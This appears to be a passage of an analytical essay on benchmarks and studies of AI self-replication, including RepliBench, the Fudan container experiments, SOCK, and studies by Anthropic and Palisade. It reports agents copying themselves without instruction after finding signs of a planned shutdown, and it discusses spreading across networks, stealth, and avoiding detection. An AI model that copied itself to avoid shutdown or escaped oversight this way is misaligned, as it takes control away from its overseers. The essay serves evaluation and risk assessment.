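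The number of families passed is no better as a measure of overall replication ability. Suppose a future model passed all 20 with a pass@10 score just over 50% in each. If replication required success in all 20 and the results were independent, the model would get through all of them about once in a million times, even with ten tries at each. The real figure would be different because the families overlap and are not 20 steps in a row, but a model could pass all 20 and still be very unlikely to replicate.

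### Dependent stages and costly retries

Without the assumption of independence, the chance of completing the chain is the chance of succeeding at the first stage, times the chance of succeeding at the second *given* success at the first, and so on. RepliBench measures each stage from a prepared start, so it doesn't provide these conditional probabilities.

Stage scores alone only loosely limit the chance of completing the whole chain. That chance can't be higher than the success rate of the weakest stage, or lower than the sum of the four success rates minus three. If all four stages succeed 90% of the time, it is between 60% and 90%. If they all succeed 60% of the time, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, so the 13% in the table could be too high or too low.

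Multiplying the scores for separate stages can underestimate success on the whole chain when a model sometimes refuses. A model that refuses to take part in 40% of runs but never fails when it takes part would score 60% on each of the four stages tested separately, and multiplying those scores gives about 13%. In a test of the whole chain, it would succeed 60% of the time, because it would complete all four stages whenever it took part.

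The 13% estimate would be too high if mistakes at one stage carried over to later ones. An agent that succeeds at each of four stages 90% of the time has a 66% chance of completing the chain. If problems left over from the first two stages reduce its success rate at each of the last two to 70%, that chance falls to 40%.

The assumption that an agent can retry without risk is also doubtful, because someone may notice a failure. The agent with a 6.7% success rate per try and up to ten tries per stage has a 6% chance of completing the chain if failures have no consequences. If each failure has a one in ten chance of being noticed and ending the attempt, the agent's chance of completing the chain falls to about 1.4%. If each failure has a one in two chance of being noticed, it falls to about one in 4,000.

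Retries may also use up money that the agent can't replace. Multiplying component scores doesn't measure these effects, so researchers have begun to test longer parts of the chain in a single run.

### Copying from one container to another

Researchers at Fudan University ran one of these tests shortly before RepliBench came out. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 agents built on different models succeeded at least once in ten trials each.

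Each agent began in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to copy itself to another container on the same physical server. The researchers gave it login details for obtaining the second container and told it to replicate, without saying how. The agent had to transfer its code and weights, install missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. Agents with larger models had two hours and the others had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success if both programs were running and the copy responded to a greeting.

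The two best Fudan agents, built on Mistral and Qwen models from 2024, succeeded in 70% of their trials. The top RepliBench score for replicating onto compute was 46%, presumably achieved by a stronger and newer model, but the Fudan agents had an easier task. They had to make one copy on a well-equipped machine, and their folder already contained the scripts for starting the model. RepliBench's Recursive Replication family requires copies across a whole network. A test of the full replication chain can be easier than a test of one part if the chain is short and the testers have prepared the environment.

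Pan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests had probably failed to bring out what their models could do. The companies had judged the risk to be low after trying some of their models on separate replication tasks, but weaker models had completed the entire chain in the Fudan study. This is a fair challenge to the second premise of an inability argument, but the tasks differed. OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's used a commercial cloud service, while the Fudan agents only had to log in to a local service with details the researchers had supplied.

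The study also found a correlation of about 0.69 between an agent's success rate and its model's score on LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability. This fits the earlier suggestion that replication skills improve along with general ability. However, some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of successful systems as both nine and 11, and the number of models as both 30 and 32.

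In another scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report cases in which it then copied itself without being instructed to. They designed the scenario to test for this behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent would copy itself in ordinary use.

A forum post about *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an earlier paper by the same group, agreed that the agents had copied themselves to another filesystem and adapted to errors on the way. But it noted that they had not met METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also requires an agent to make money and acquire computing power. The post suggested asking what kinds of self-replication exist and which systems can do each.

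### Grading replication by levels

SOCK, published in September 2025, takes that approach. Raizada and colleagues believed it was the first benchmark suite for self-replication, although RepliBench had come out five months earlier. SOCK has separate scales for replication and persistence, each from 0 to 5. On the replication scale, copying a file within a folder is level 0, copying to a neighbouring container is level 2, and reaching a remote machine is level 3. The persistence scale starts with programs that stop when the agent does and ends with hardware-level control.

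Eight models each attempted five tasks and succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task pairs (65%). The highest level any model reached on each scale was 2, but no task went above level 2, so the results don't show whether the models could reach a higher level.

Raizada and colleagues describe SOCK as a response to the lack of an end-to-end test, but it also tests parts. The agent keeps no memory between tasks, and the task with the highest replication level requires no persistence. A model could therefore reach level 2 on both the replication and persistence scales without making a copy on another machine that kept itself running. SOCK does not test acquiring money and compute because it is hard to simulate, although Raizada and colleagues consider it central to the higher levels of persistence.

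SOCK's overall score is an even less direct measure of whether a model can replicate. For each task, it multiplies factors for success, depth of copying, speed, stealth and skill, and reduces the result if the agent uses a lot of computing resources. Failed attempts can earn partial credit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, but both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored only 7.58 because it was slow and exceeded its budgets. The number of tasks passed is more informative about which steps a model can complete.

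### Small models and the complete chain

Anthropic's October 2026 study comes closest to testing how performance on the component tasks differs from performance on the whole process. Zhou and Freeman found that the small models that struggled with the whole process could complete many of its steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and its component results alone would have looked impressive.

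In the test of the full sequence, agents had to spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The Dispute Index reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete it, reaching all eight machines in four of its five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%.

The imitation devices made success easier by accepting connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. The imitation devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying. It stayed on a separate server, and turning off that server would have stopped the spread.

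Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. He is right that this was not replication in the full sense, since the machines could not run a copy of the controlling model. But the test still distinguished models that could complete the whole sequence from those that could complete only parts of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

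Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* made a stronger claim, reporting that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026.

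None of these tests covers all four of RepliBench's domains in one run.

| Test | Obtaining weights | Obtaining resources | Replicating onto compute | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Weights already in the agent's folder | Login details supplied | One copy on the same physical server | Not required in the main test |
| SOCK | Not tested | Outside the benchmark | Copying a program to a neighbouring container | Scheduled restart, as a separate task |
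| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2's weights already public | Devices open without a login | Spread across eight imitation devices | Not part of the reported result |

### Objections about realism

The rise from 6% to 81% in a year came from Palisade Research's May 2026 study, which used a deliberately weak test network. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's researchers said that, as far as they knew, their result was the "first documented instance of AI self-replication via hacking". A test on a weak network can support that claim, but it can't show that the agents could spread through a well-defended one.

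Outside experts raised this problem in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Their main practical objection was that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One expert said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate. The same expert was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary cyberattacks.

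The objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. By the earlier file-size estimate, a model with 14 billion parameters would take up about 28 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues reported that a Qwen model of that size copied itself in 30% of its trials. However, Anthropic's results suggest that small models still struggle with longer chains of steps, so the models that are easiest to move are also the most likely to make a mistake.
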